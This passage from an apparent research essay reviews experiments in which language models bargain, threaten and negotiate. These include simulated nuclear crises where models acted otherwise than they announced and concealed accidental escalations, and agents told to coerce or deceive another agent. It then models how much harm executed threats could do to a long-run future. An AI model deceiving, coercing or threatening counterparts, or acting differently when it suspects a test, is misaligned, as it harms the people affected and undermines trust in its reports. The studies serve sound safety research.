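Premise 6 of the optimistic argument is that AI systems will bargain well by the time they can do great harm. Researchers can't test those systems yet, but they have put existing language models into simulated conflicts where the models can threaten, refuse and punish one another.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) describes Project Kahn, a set of simulated crises between two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

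On every turn, each model assessed the situation and its opponent's credibility, and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it would do and separately chose what it would actually do. The announcement could include a conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that"). The models picked their actions from 30 descriptions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each description had a score between −95 and 1,000 that the models could not see. Both sides chose simultaneously and saw each other's announcements and actions only afterwards.

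### Whether the models did what they announced

Payne counts an action as matching an announcement if their scores are within 50 points of each other. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. In some of the mismatches, the model acted more harshly than it had announced. GPT-5.2 did clearly less than it had announced 15 per cent of the time, Claude 10.5 per cent and Gemini 26 per cent.

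These results do not establish that the models carried out three-quarters or more of their threats. Many of the announcements concerned diplomatic protests or ordinary military operations. The 50-point margin is also wide at the lower end of the scale. A state that announced a full-scale assault, which scores 80, but only held military exercises, which score 40, would count as having kept its word. Most importantly, a threat in the sense used here gives the target a chance to give in before the action follows, and the opponent saw these announcements too late to do so.

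When Claude's actions didn't match its announcements, it had mostly gone further than announced. It matched its announcement 84 per cent of the time when it chose an action scoring below 200, but went further 70 per cent of the time when it chose one scoring between 200 and 500. An execution rate would not capture this, because it records only whether the threatened harm occurs and not any harm beyond it.

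### How opponents answered threats

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats. On the next turn, the opponent de-escalated after 77 of them (27 per cent) and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 208. Payne concludes that the threats failed more often than they succeeded. But many of them were meant to deter, like GPT-5.2's warning that it would respond to further advances. If an opponent obeyed such a threat by advancing no further but did not de-escalate, Payne would count the threat as a failure. He also does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

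He also doesn't report how often the models carried out these 285 threats, which would require checking, for each one, whether the opponent crossed the stated line and what the threatener then did. He says GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats, consistently failed to back them with matching action. Claude made 34, and its actions matched its statements more closely. Opponents still de-escalated after 27 per cent of GPT-5.2's threats and 29 per cent of Claude's, so a record of following through seems to have made little immediate difference.

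The models rated each other's resolve every turn, and GPT-5.2 was rated highly credible 51 per cent of the time, more often than either rival was. In games without a deadline, however, its opponents believed it would hold back rather than carry out its threats, and they escalated because of this.

No model in the Project Kahn simulation ever chose any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that a sensible target gives in to a credible threat, because the simulation awards territory to whichever side escalates further, and one side's gain is always the other's loss. In Fearon's account of war, two states can find a deal because fighting destroys something both would like to keep.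 Project Kahn's battles wore down both sides' forces, but only territory decided who won, so there was usually no deal that would have left both players better off.

Some of the figures for nuclear use also mix threats with attacks. Payne reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 per cent of games, counting every action that scored 450 or more, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to attack cities. Three all-out nuclear wars did occur, but only one was deliberate, when Gemini struck on the fourth turn of a game. The other two began when GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a random accident built into the simulation escalated it.

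Accidents of this kind happened on 46 turns, and only the side responsible knew that it had not intended the escalation. The instructions prompted the models to consider revealing this, but none ever did, even though the misunderstanding could have led to war. An opponent might not have believed them, for the same reason that Alice would not believe Bob's claims about his losses.

### What changed when time ran out

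Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the models were told that the crisis would end after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Its median peak score rose from 175, which stands for moving nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one.

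One of these games shows how a long record of restraint can mislead an opponent. In a crisis with a 20-turn limit, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini's forecast for the next turn was that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing" (Alpha was GPT-5.2's country). GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and an accident turned it into all-out war.

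GPT-5.2 escalated when it was behind and had no other way left to gain territory. This is consistent with the chain-store argument, which concerns threats that harm the threatener if carried out. Near the end of a series, a threatener has no reason to follow through on such a threat because there are no later opponents to deter. The result shows that a deadline can make a model far more willing to use force, which is relevant to worries about AI systems competing under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would carry out a threat that gained it nothing.

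The four scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. Two of them described an imminent nuclear attack or the violent overthrow of the model's government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

The games between identical models offer some evidence on whether agents that reason alike will cooperate, as some hope. Claude's game against its copy reached nuclear levels on turn 4 and ended in a decisive victory on turn 7. GPT-5.2 and its copy played all 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. One game per model proves little, but Claude's shows that shared training doesn't guarantee a peaceful outcome, at least when the two copies have different roles and neither can commit.

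Worried researchers also predict that agents will sometimes badly underestimate how firm their opponents are. The models did so in between 6 and 11 per cent of their forecasts, which were at least 200 points too low.

### Negotiations that ended without a deal

Unlike the nuclear war in Project Kahn, arranging a meeting allows a compromise that both sides prefer to failure. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents arrange a meeting for their users. They told one agent either to negotiate fairly or to get its preferred time through persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could make the other agent worse off. Six attacking models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, each faced three targets, with about 100 runs per pairing and method.

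A fair negotiator got its preferred meeting time in 2.7 per cent of runs. An agent told to coerce got it in 53.5 per cent, but another 44.7 per cent of its runs ended with no meeting. Most of these failures involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target. When targets offered a compromise time, the coercive agent tended to hold out for the time it preferred. Its runs were limited to 8 turns, while the others could last for 12, and a longer limit might have reduced the share of failures.

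The researchers scored a preferred time as 1, an acceptable one as 0.5, and a costly time or no meeting as 0. The coercive agents therefore averaged at most about 0.54, barely above the 0.5 they would have scored by always accepting a compromise. If targets had followed the rule of occasionally accepting unfair offers, they would have had to refuse just over half the time to make coercion pointless. These targets refused nearly that often, though they showed no sign of following such a rule. Coercion raised the attacker's score in 9 of the 18 pairings and lowered it in 7, so whether it helped depended on the other agent.

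These figures measure failed negotiations, not how many threats the agents made or carried out. Claude models almost never threatened anyone, even when told to coerce. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 of 2,221 runs across all the study's settings, always in the scheduling task, where it threatened a bad review or report. This supports an optimistic view that doesn't rely on game theory, which is that training makes some systems reluctant to threaten. A self-interested agent in the scheduling task would also have done better to lie than to threaten, since deception won the preferred time in 69.7 per cent of runs and led to failure in only 13.4 per cent.

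A second experiment comes closer to testing the optimists' unproven claim that nobody makes demands of a target that reliably refuses. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another chose a plan to put to the vote, and any of the three could veto it, which gave every group a fallback payoff. In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to groups 1, 2 and 3. Group 2's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but group 1's representative proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. Group 2's representative vetoed it, and every group got the fallback.

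The targets in this game were highly predictable, vetoing all 83 offers that would have lowered their scores and approving all 37 that helped everyone. The proposer had all the payoffs, the request and a reminder that it needed three votes. In 54 of 60 games, it still made an offer that was bound to fail. Choosing among the four plans at random would have produced an acceptable offer about half the time.

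When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, doomed offers fell to 29 of 60. Because a short list of numbers nearly halved these failures, far more capable systems are unlikely to have the same problem. But the failures show that a policy of refusing protects a target only if the other side takes that policy into account, and a model can have all the necessary facts and not do so. The vetoes here only preserved the fallback. If each had triggered a threatened punishment, 54 of 60 games would have ended in harm.

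*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used the ultimatum game, the classic test of refusing unfair offers, to see whether emotions affect language models as they affect people. The researchers induced a neutral, sad or disgusted state through a prompt or similar steering, then offered the models every whole amount below half of various sums. Most models refused more often in the sad or disgusted state, as people do. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from the many published descriptions of the game. Refusal rates that change with an induced mood are a poor match for a rule that bases the rate on what the proposer stands to gain, and an opponent might learn to manipulate the model's mood to change how often it refuses.

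### Broken promises and missing retaliation

Carrying out a threat is one way of keeping one's word, so experiments on promises are indirectly relevant. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each, and used another model to judge which promises were kept. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises, and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent.

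Whether the models kept a promise depended more on the kind of promise than on which model made it. The four models broke between 10 and 30 per cent of their promises to stay out of another player's way, but between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Carrying out a threat, like keeping a promise to help, usually requires a player to act and give something up. If the same pattern held for threats, these models would often bluff. They would carry out fewer threats, but their targets would also have a reason to defy them. Duffy and colleagues did not measure threats, though, and a player may abandon a promised attack just because it has found a better move.

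A model's reliability in one game is also a poor predictor of its reliability in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families broke stated commitments over ten rounds of several games. The Llama model broke 98 per cent of its commitments in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 10 per cent in one about sharing a common resource.

Language models seem to punish differently from people when nobody has announced the punishment in advance. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to penalise others. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next. Agents that don't retaliate are less likely to get caught in a cycle of revenge, but they are easier to exploit.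 Retaliation may be one of the main things that keep extortion rare.

### Strategies that everyone can read

Some experiments give models a limited version of the transparency that optimists expect from advanced AI. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs that could read each other's code before playing. Even with this transparency, only some of the programs cooperated, while others maximised their own payoff and some were deceptive.

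*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum of money equally or takes all of it. The other player has no say. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played as dictator against every strategy, including itself.

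The winner was a strategy called Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, and a purely selfish strategy came last. This supports the optimists' view that transparency rewards conditional cooperation, but the payoffs helped Mirror, because receiving half the money was worth about five times what giving it away cost. Two Mirrors had no logical reason to share with each other, because "share if the other would share" is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking, but Claude chose sharing. Two programs that read each other's code could likewise settle on either of two stable outcomes.

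Two of the other strategies were meant to police the rest. Cooperation Coalition shared with cooperative players but took everything from those who were generous to exploiters. Chivalry took everything from anyone who would exploit an innocent, unconditionally generous player. Cooperation Coalition took from these innocent players because they were generous even to exploiters, so Chivalry punished it, and Cooperation Coalition punished Chivalry in return. Excluding the selfish strategy, dictators took everything in 10 of 64 decisions, and these two strategies accounted for 8 of the 10.

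Kokotajlo's two AGIs went to war in much the same way, each enforcing its own standard of fairness. Here each side could read the other's full rule before acting, but this made no difference because each rule required the punishment that the other condemned. The two strategies still finished second and third, so selecting for high scores would not have quickly eliminated either. However, Glass's dictators lose nothing by punishing, since taking the money is also the profitable choice. Punishment might be rarer if it left the punisher worse off.

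### What the numbers measure

None of these studies gives an execution rate for threats, and their figures are easy to mistake for one.

| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Models did clearly less than they announced 10.5 to 26% of the time | Announcements of all kinds that the models failed to follow |
| Payne | Opponents de-escalated after 27% of 285 conditional threats | Threats made, and roughly how many worked |
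| Smith and colleagues | 44.7% of negotiations failed when one agent had instructions to coerce | Failed bargaining |
| Ali | Targets vetoed 54 of 60 offers, or 29 of 60 when the proposer saw a count | Refusals of harmful offers |
| Duffy and colleagues | Models broke 35 to 51% of promises | Promises |
| Glass | Dictators took everything in 10 of 64 decisions, leaving out the selfish strategy | Refusals to share under openly stated rules |

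Even a direct measurement would depend heavily on the instructions. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote a prompt to encourage aggression, one model's share of orders to stay put fell from 59 to 24 per cent. Smaller changes can matter as much. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a sure outcome in a task about its own autonomy, the model declined to answer 89 per cent of the time if the gamble came first and 1 per cent if the sure outcome did.

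The models may also have recognised that nobody would really be hurt. Smith and colleagues did not control for this, and they note that it could bias the results either way. A model that suspects a test might behave more carefully because of its safety training, or more recklessly because it sees no real consequences. Nobody could die in Project Kahn, so its leaders' readiness to use nuclear weapons may reflect how models play war games as much as what they would do in a war.

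A more basic problem is that these models could not bind themselves. In Project Kahn, each model could reconsider every threat on the next turn. The theory of incompatible commitments concerns agents that can't reconsider, and the theory of why threats would never need to be carried out also relies on commitments that the other side can check. Glass's documents are closer to such commitments, since the judge applies them as written, but no model chose when to commit or risked committing before it knew what others had done. The experiments therefore can't show whether capable agents would race to commit, or whether threateners would give up against an agent that follows logical decision theory.

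### Early systems and their instructions

Developers have already released stronger models than most of those in these experiments, and mistakes caused by poor calculation should become less common. The results from 2025 and 2026 are therefore weak evidence about how mature AI systems would bargain. They may be more relevant to the first systems with real power to bargain, which may be much closer to present models and could make commitments that their successors inherit. DiGiovanni's concern about crude early promises to punish refusals applies to those first systems.

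Because prompts influence how models behave, the experiments are a poor guide to what a model would do by default, but a government or company that used an AI system in a crisis would also write a prompt. Payne told the models that allies were watching, that backing down would invite further challenges and that time was short. Real leaders often believe such things and could easily include them in the instructions for a system that negotiates on their behalf. If a system is cautious under one description of a crisis and ready to use nuclear weapons under another, its safety would depend on which description its users happened to give it.

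## How much suffering a small rate of executed threats could cause

Premise 7 of the optimistic argument is that if AI systems carry out very few of their threats, those few will cause little suffering in total. Whether this is true depends on how many resources back the threats and how much harm those resources can do. Both could be enormous if civilisation spreads to other galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a distant future in which groups with different values each control some of these resources, and hope that the groups would trade. For example, most people might want something like today's society without its worst flaws, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI might also make contracts unbreakable and negotiation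 almost free. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of compromise is the most likely route to a very good future.

But a group can also threaten to produce whatever another group most wants to avoid. Differences in values make such threats easier to make, because the threatener may not mind the harm at all. If every group came to agree about what was bad, each would be reluctant to produce it, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't expect such agreement. They compare moral views to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

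They describe what would follow if executed threats used a small but meaningful share of future resources. They don't estimate that share, and they haven't studied threats in depth.

### The break-even share

Let f be the share of all resources that goes into carrying out threats, and suppose the rest does as much good as it possibly could. If each unit spent on an executed threat does k times as much harm as a unit of good use does good, the net value of the future, as a fraction of the best possible, is

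(1 − f) − k × f.

The net value is zero when f = 1/(1 + k). If k is 1, executed threats would have to use half of all resources to cancel out everything good. If k is 99, 1 per cent is enough.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives an example in which 1 per cent of resources are used to carry out threats. If harm and good count equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources do no good and one because they do harm. If harm counts a hundred times as much as good, the future is slightly worse than nothing. The example assumes that the resources cause as much harm as they could, so the multiple would be lower for milder threats.

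The formula also optimistically assumes that people use all other resources perfectly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that a future in which humanity survives will achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its potential, and this guess excludes s-risks. If the remaining resources achieve 10 per cent of their potential, the break-even share is 0.1/(0.1 + k), which is much lower.

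| Harm per unit, compared with the best use (k) | Break-even share if all other resources do as much good as possible | Break-even share if they achieve 10% of their potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.1% |

### Why k is so uncertain

The number k combines a fact about what resources can produce with a judgement about how much suffering matters relative to happiness. If the same computing power could produce three times as much suffering as happiness, and suffering deserved five times as much weight, k would be 15 and the break-even share in the ideal case would be 6.25 per cent.

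MacAskill estimates that someone unsure which moral view is right should give suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. He also expects people to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and he thinks s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that improving good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing s-risks, though he is far from certain.

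Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that purpose-built hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain from the same energy. Knutsson (2017) objects that it is unclear what a unit of pleasure or pain would be. For example, we couldn't say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce without deciding what counts as a unit of each. He adds that the hardware for pain might be cheaper to build even if it cost the same to run.

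Existing minds give some reason to think k is above 1. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that an animal's worst experiences are usually more intense than its best, and that most of us would not endure minutes of torture in exchange for any joy of the same length. Shulman attributes this difference to evolution, in which case engineered minds might not share it. A reply from the Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the best possible pleasure would match the worst possible suffering even in engineered minds. On some Epicurean views, for instance, pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. These arguments don't establish a value for k, and an optimist's assumption that it is 1 is as speculative as a pessimist's assumption that it is 99.

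### Moral views that are sensitive to a little harm

The formula treats value as proportional to resources, so a future with twice the resources is twice as good. On other views, there is a limit to how good a future can be, and the effect of threats depends on how good and bad combine. One can subtract the bad from the good and apply the limit to the result, which MacAskill calls joint aggregation, or apply limits to the good and the bad separately and then add the results.

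The difference can be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of good are worth x/(1 + x) and x units of bad are worth -x/(1 + x). One unit of good is then worth 1/2, and no amount is worth more than 1.

| Contents of the future | Value with joint aggregation | Value with separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 99 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 990 units of good, 10 of bad | 0.999 | 0.09 |

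One per cent of the contents is bad in both rows, which hardly matters with joint aggregation. With separate aggregation, it removes half the value of the smaller future and nine-tenths of the value of the larger one, because the good is already near its limit while the bad can still get much worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more extreme case, in which one pleasant star system achieves half of all possible value. If civilisation filled 10²² star systems and a single one were bad, the future could not be "mostly great", which they define as at least half as good as the best that humanity could achieve. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent.

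Their results for different views are as follows.

| Moral view | If executed threats use a small but meaningful share | If nobody carries out such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Limited good, joint aggregation, bad not much weightier | Mostly great future likely | Trade can make the future mostly great |
| Limited good, joint aggregation, bad much weightier | Mostly great future unlikely | Trade can make the future mostly great |
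| Limited good, separate aggregation, similar or larger limit on bad | Net value of zero at most | Trade can make the future mostly great |
| Limited good, separate aggregation, no limit on bad or a far larger one | Probably worse than nothing | Trade can make the future mostly great |
| Unlimited good, bad not much weightier | Uncertain | Doubtful, because groups with such views may gain little from trade |
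| Unlimited good, bad much weightier | Mostly great future unlikely | Doubtful for the same reason |

The first and fifth views are the least sensitive. Classical utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to happiness and suffering and sets no limit on either, is an example of the fifth. On this view, a 1 per cent share causes a loss of only 2 percentage points if k is 1. A larger worry is that other groups will use most resources for things that are nearly worthless by its standard.

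Moorhouse and MacAskill find the first view hard to accept. In the illustration, a future with 1,000 units of good and 1,000 of bad has a value of zero, but ten more units of good raise its value to 0.91. It seems strange that such a small change could make so large a future nearly perfect. They conclude that most of the views they considered are sensitive to executed threats.

However, separate aggregation makes almost any suffering decisive, and threats are only one possible source of it. If there were a limit on how much suffering could count, and the future already contained a lot of suffering from other causes, preventing threats would add little value on that view. Preventing them would add the most value in a future that was otherwise almost free of suffering.

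### From an execution rate to a share of resources

The share f depends on how often threateners carry out their threats and on how much they have staked on them. Let s be the share of all resources that threateners would spend on harm if every target refused, and let e be the share of those resources that they actually spend. Then

f = s × e.

The table uses invented values and assumes that all other resources do as much good as possible.

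| Resources staked on threats (s) | Share of them spent (e) | Share of all resources (f) | Net value if k = 1 | Net value if k = 10 | Net value if k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 98% | 89% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 90% | 45% | −400% |

The first row has the highest value of e but the least harm. The optimists' arguments are mostly about e, and very little research addresses s. The range for e is also wide, since the rate of clashes in the 60/40 game varied between one in a million encounters and all of them.

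An ordinary execution rate counts all threats equally, whatever their size, so it can differ greatly from e. Suppose threateners make 100 threats, staking 0.1 per cent of all resources on each of 99 threats and 10 per cent on the other. If they carry out only one threat, the execution rate is 1 per cent whichever threat it is, but f is 0.1 per cent for a small threat and 10 per cent for the large one.

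Threateners can also use the same resources repeatedly, because a threat uses up few of them when the target gives in. Suppose a group threatens 100 times in a row to use the same galaxy for harm, and each time has a 1 per cent chance of having to carry out the threat. The chance that it eventually does so is 63 per cent. A rate that seems negligible for one threat may therefore matter for a long-lived agent that keeps making threats.

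### Whether threateners carry out worse threats less often

The worst threats might never be carried out, because they are the most frightening and targets will give in. We can see when this holds by changing the earlier example, in which only Bob knows how much he would lose if Alice spent $500 to press her button. Suppose the button could now cost him any amount up to $100,000, instead of $10,000, and he has enough money to meet any demand she makes.

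| Bob's possible loss | Alice's demand | Execution rate | Bob's average loss from executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | $4,750 | 47.5% | $1,128 |
| Up to $100,000 | $4,750 | 4.75% | $113 |
| Up to $100,000 | $49,750 | 49.75% | $12,375 |

If Alice makes the same demand, the worse threat does less damage on average, because Bob refuses only a tenth as often. But her best response to the new button is to demand more. Bob then refuses about as often as before, and the average damage is eleven times as large. A worse threat is safer only if something stops the threatener from asking for more, such as a limit on what the target owns.

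Worse conflicts were a stronger deterrent in the 60/40 game, where clashes became so much rarer that the average damage fell. But a clash in that game hurt both sides equally. If one group threatens to cause suffering it doesn't care about, making the threat worse deters the target much more than the threatener.

### Cheaper threats and indifferent targets

*ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), doubts that anyone would bother to threaten suffering on an enormous scale. It argues that most people would ignore a threat to make simulated beings suffer, and that even someone who cared about those beings would also respond to conventional threats against family, career or reputation, which take fewer resources. The examples in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) are conventional threats, such as using AI surveillance to find private information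 and threatening to reveal it.

This is a good reason to expect mostly conventional threats against people today. It is weaker for a group that controls many galaxies, which may be hard to hurt directly but may care a great deal about what happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that a threat to cause harm usually gives more leverage than a threat to destroy or withhold something good, if both burden the threatener equally. A threatener who wanted concessions from a group that cared mainly about suffering would therefore have some reason to threaten to cause suffering.

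But if few groups care about such harm, threatening it gains less. On average, a threatener who judges its targets correctly will spend less on carrying out threats than it collects from targets who give in, because otherwise the threats would not be worth making. With the $10,000 button, Alice collected an average of $2,494 and spent $238. So if the groups that would respond to a threat of mass suffering own 0.01 per cent of all resources, carrying out profitable threats of this kind can't use more than 0.01 per cent of all resources. Even if k is 99, the future then loses at most 1 per cent of its value. If those groups own 1 per cent, threats could cancel everything good in the future.

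The limit doesn't apply to threateners who are spiteful or who misjudge their targets. Two groups with incompatible commitments might each expect to profit, but together spend far more than either could have gained. Groups indifferent to the harm would have little reason of their own to stop it.

Optimists can also point out that an executed threat need not make anyone suffer. If an AI system cares only about making paperclips, a rival can threaten to destroy paperclips, and a war between two such systems might waste resources without hurting anyone. Surrogate goals would deliberately create harmless targets like these. Suppose threateners spend 1 per cent of all resources on executed threats, but only a tenth of that on harming beings who can feel. If k is 99, the net value is then about 89 per cent, compared with zero if all of that spending went to harming them. AI systems that act for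 people or have partly learned human values are more worrying, because they are more likely to care about suffering and so to attract threats of it.

### Whether the harm would last

Wars end, and two capable systems would be unlikely to start one that they expected to last forever. If a threatener used a tenth of all resources for a hundredth of the time that civilisation lasts, f would be only 0.1 per cent. A threatener that can still choose has good reason to stop once it has nothing more to gain, as the argument about the last target suggests.

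The exception is a threatener that has handed the decision to a successor that can't back down. The successor might keep carrying out the threat long after the dispute stopped mattering to anyone. How long the harm lasts would then depend on the terms of the commitment. A threat that ends after a fixed time might be nearly as persuasive, and threateners would probably prefer it if it saved them resources. But an early system might commit carelessly, for several reasons given in earlier sections.

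### Laws against threats

If advanced AI can enforce contracts perfectly, it might also be able to enforce a ban on threats. Forethought's two writers are not sure that all groups would agree to such a ban or that it would last. A group that expected to profit from threats might demand compensation for accepting the ban, which could itself be extortion. The writers list a separate danger, that a body strong enough to stop threats everywhere could also ban things that only a minority values.

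A law against threats would also be hard to write. Existing laws often criminalize threats of violence, and many legal systems have rules about contracts signed under duress. But Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money by telling her he will be sad if she refuses, even if his sadness would distress her. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these gaps in the law may mean there is no objective place to draw the line.

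Moral trade makes this difficulty worse. You can pay a seller to free a caged bird, and both of you may be glad of the deal. But if the seller caught the bird because people like you pay to free them, the deal looks more like extortion. A law could have courts ask what the seller would have done if nobody had been willing to pay. But Forethought points out that some groups could change their own values so that they really wanted to produce what others consider bad. Such a group could truthfully say that it was only pursuing its own aims, and a court would have to investigate why it adopted them.

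Even so, a law that covered only the clearest cases could be very valuable. If k is 99 and executed threats would otherwise use 1 per cent of resources, preventing nine-tenths of them raises the net value from zero to 90 per cent of everything that civilisation could achieve. If k is 10, preventing all of them raises it by up to 11 percentage points. This supports Moorhouse and MacAskill's recommendation to try hard to prevent such threats, even at considerable sacrifice.

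### What targets lose by giving in

Threats can also do damage when nobody carries them out. Suppose people with good values own 10 per cent of all resources, and what everyone else does is neither good nor bad. If extortion takes four-fifths of what those people own, the value of the future falls from 10 per cent of its maximum to 2 per cent. If k is 10, executed threats would have to use 0.8 per cent of all resources to do the same damage.

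If the threatener has staked 2 per cent of all resources and is certain to follow through, refusing leads to a loss of 20 percentage points, compared with 8 for giving in. Refusing is better only if the threatener is less than 40 per cent likely to follow through, leaving aside the effect on later threats. That effect could be important, because giving in would leave the threatener with more resources to stake next time.

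In this example, executed threats can make the value of the future negative, while extortion alone can at worst reduce it to zero, unless the threatener uses its gains to do harm. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extreme suffering might therefore accept much successful extortion to prevent a few executed threats, while someone who mainly wants a flourishing future might not.

### Why so little is published

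Moorhouse and MacAskill say that public writing on threats is very limited, and they point readers to only two discussions, by Clifton and Baumann. They explain that researchers are reluctant to spread their work because merely learning about the topic can sometimes make threats more likely. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Drawing attention to an idea can be hazardous even if many people already know it.

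*ASI Already Knows About Torture* argues for openness because a superintelligent system wouldn't need our help to think of threats, and people have threatened each other with eternal torment for thousands of years. It also argues that a small, closed circle is unlikely to solve such a complex problem, and favors having more people try different approaches.

One reader replied that these arguments had merit but weren't new, and recommended roughly the current level of caution. The reader was more concerned about how the author had raised them. If many people decide separately whether to publish something, the most optimistic may publish it even if most of the others think it dangerous. Publishing later is also easier than withdrawing something already public, so the reader advised first discussing such doubts privately with people who are more worried. The author answered that several private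 conversations had produced no convincing counterargument.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biological weapons, complain that people can end a discussion by calling something an information hazard, and needn't give reasons because the reasons might be hazardous too. Discussion may then move to places with no rules. Outsiders can't tell whether researchers who study threats have unpublished evidence that the danger is large or haven't done the work.

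The claim that a superintelligent system would think of threats unaided is convincing, but it doesn't apply to people or to weaker AI systems that learn from what people write. Giving them a detailed description of a particular threat seems much riskier than giving them a general estimate of how many resources threateners might stake and how often they would follow through. Researchers could publish more of these estimates without describing particular threats in detail.
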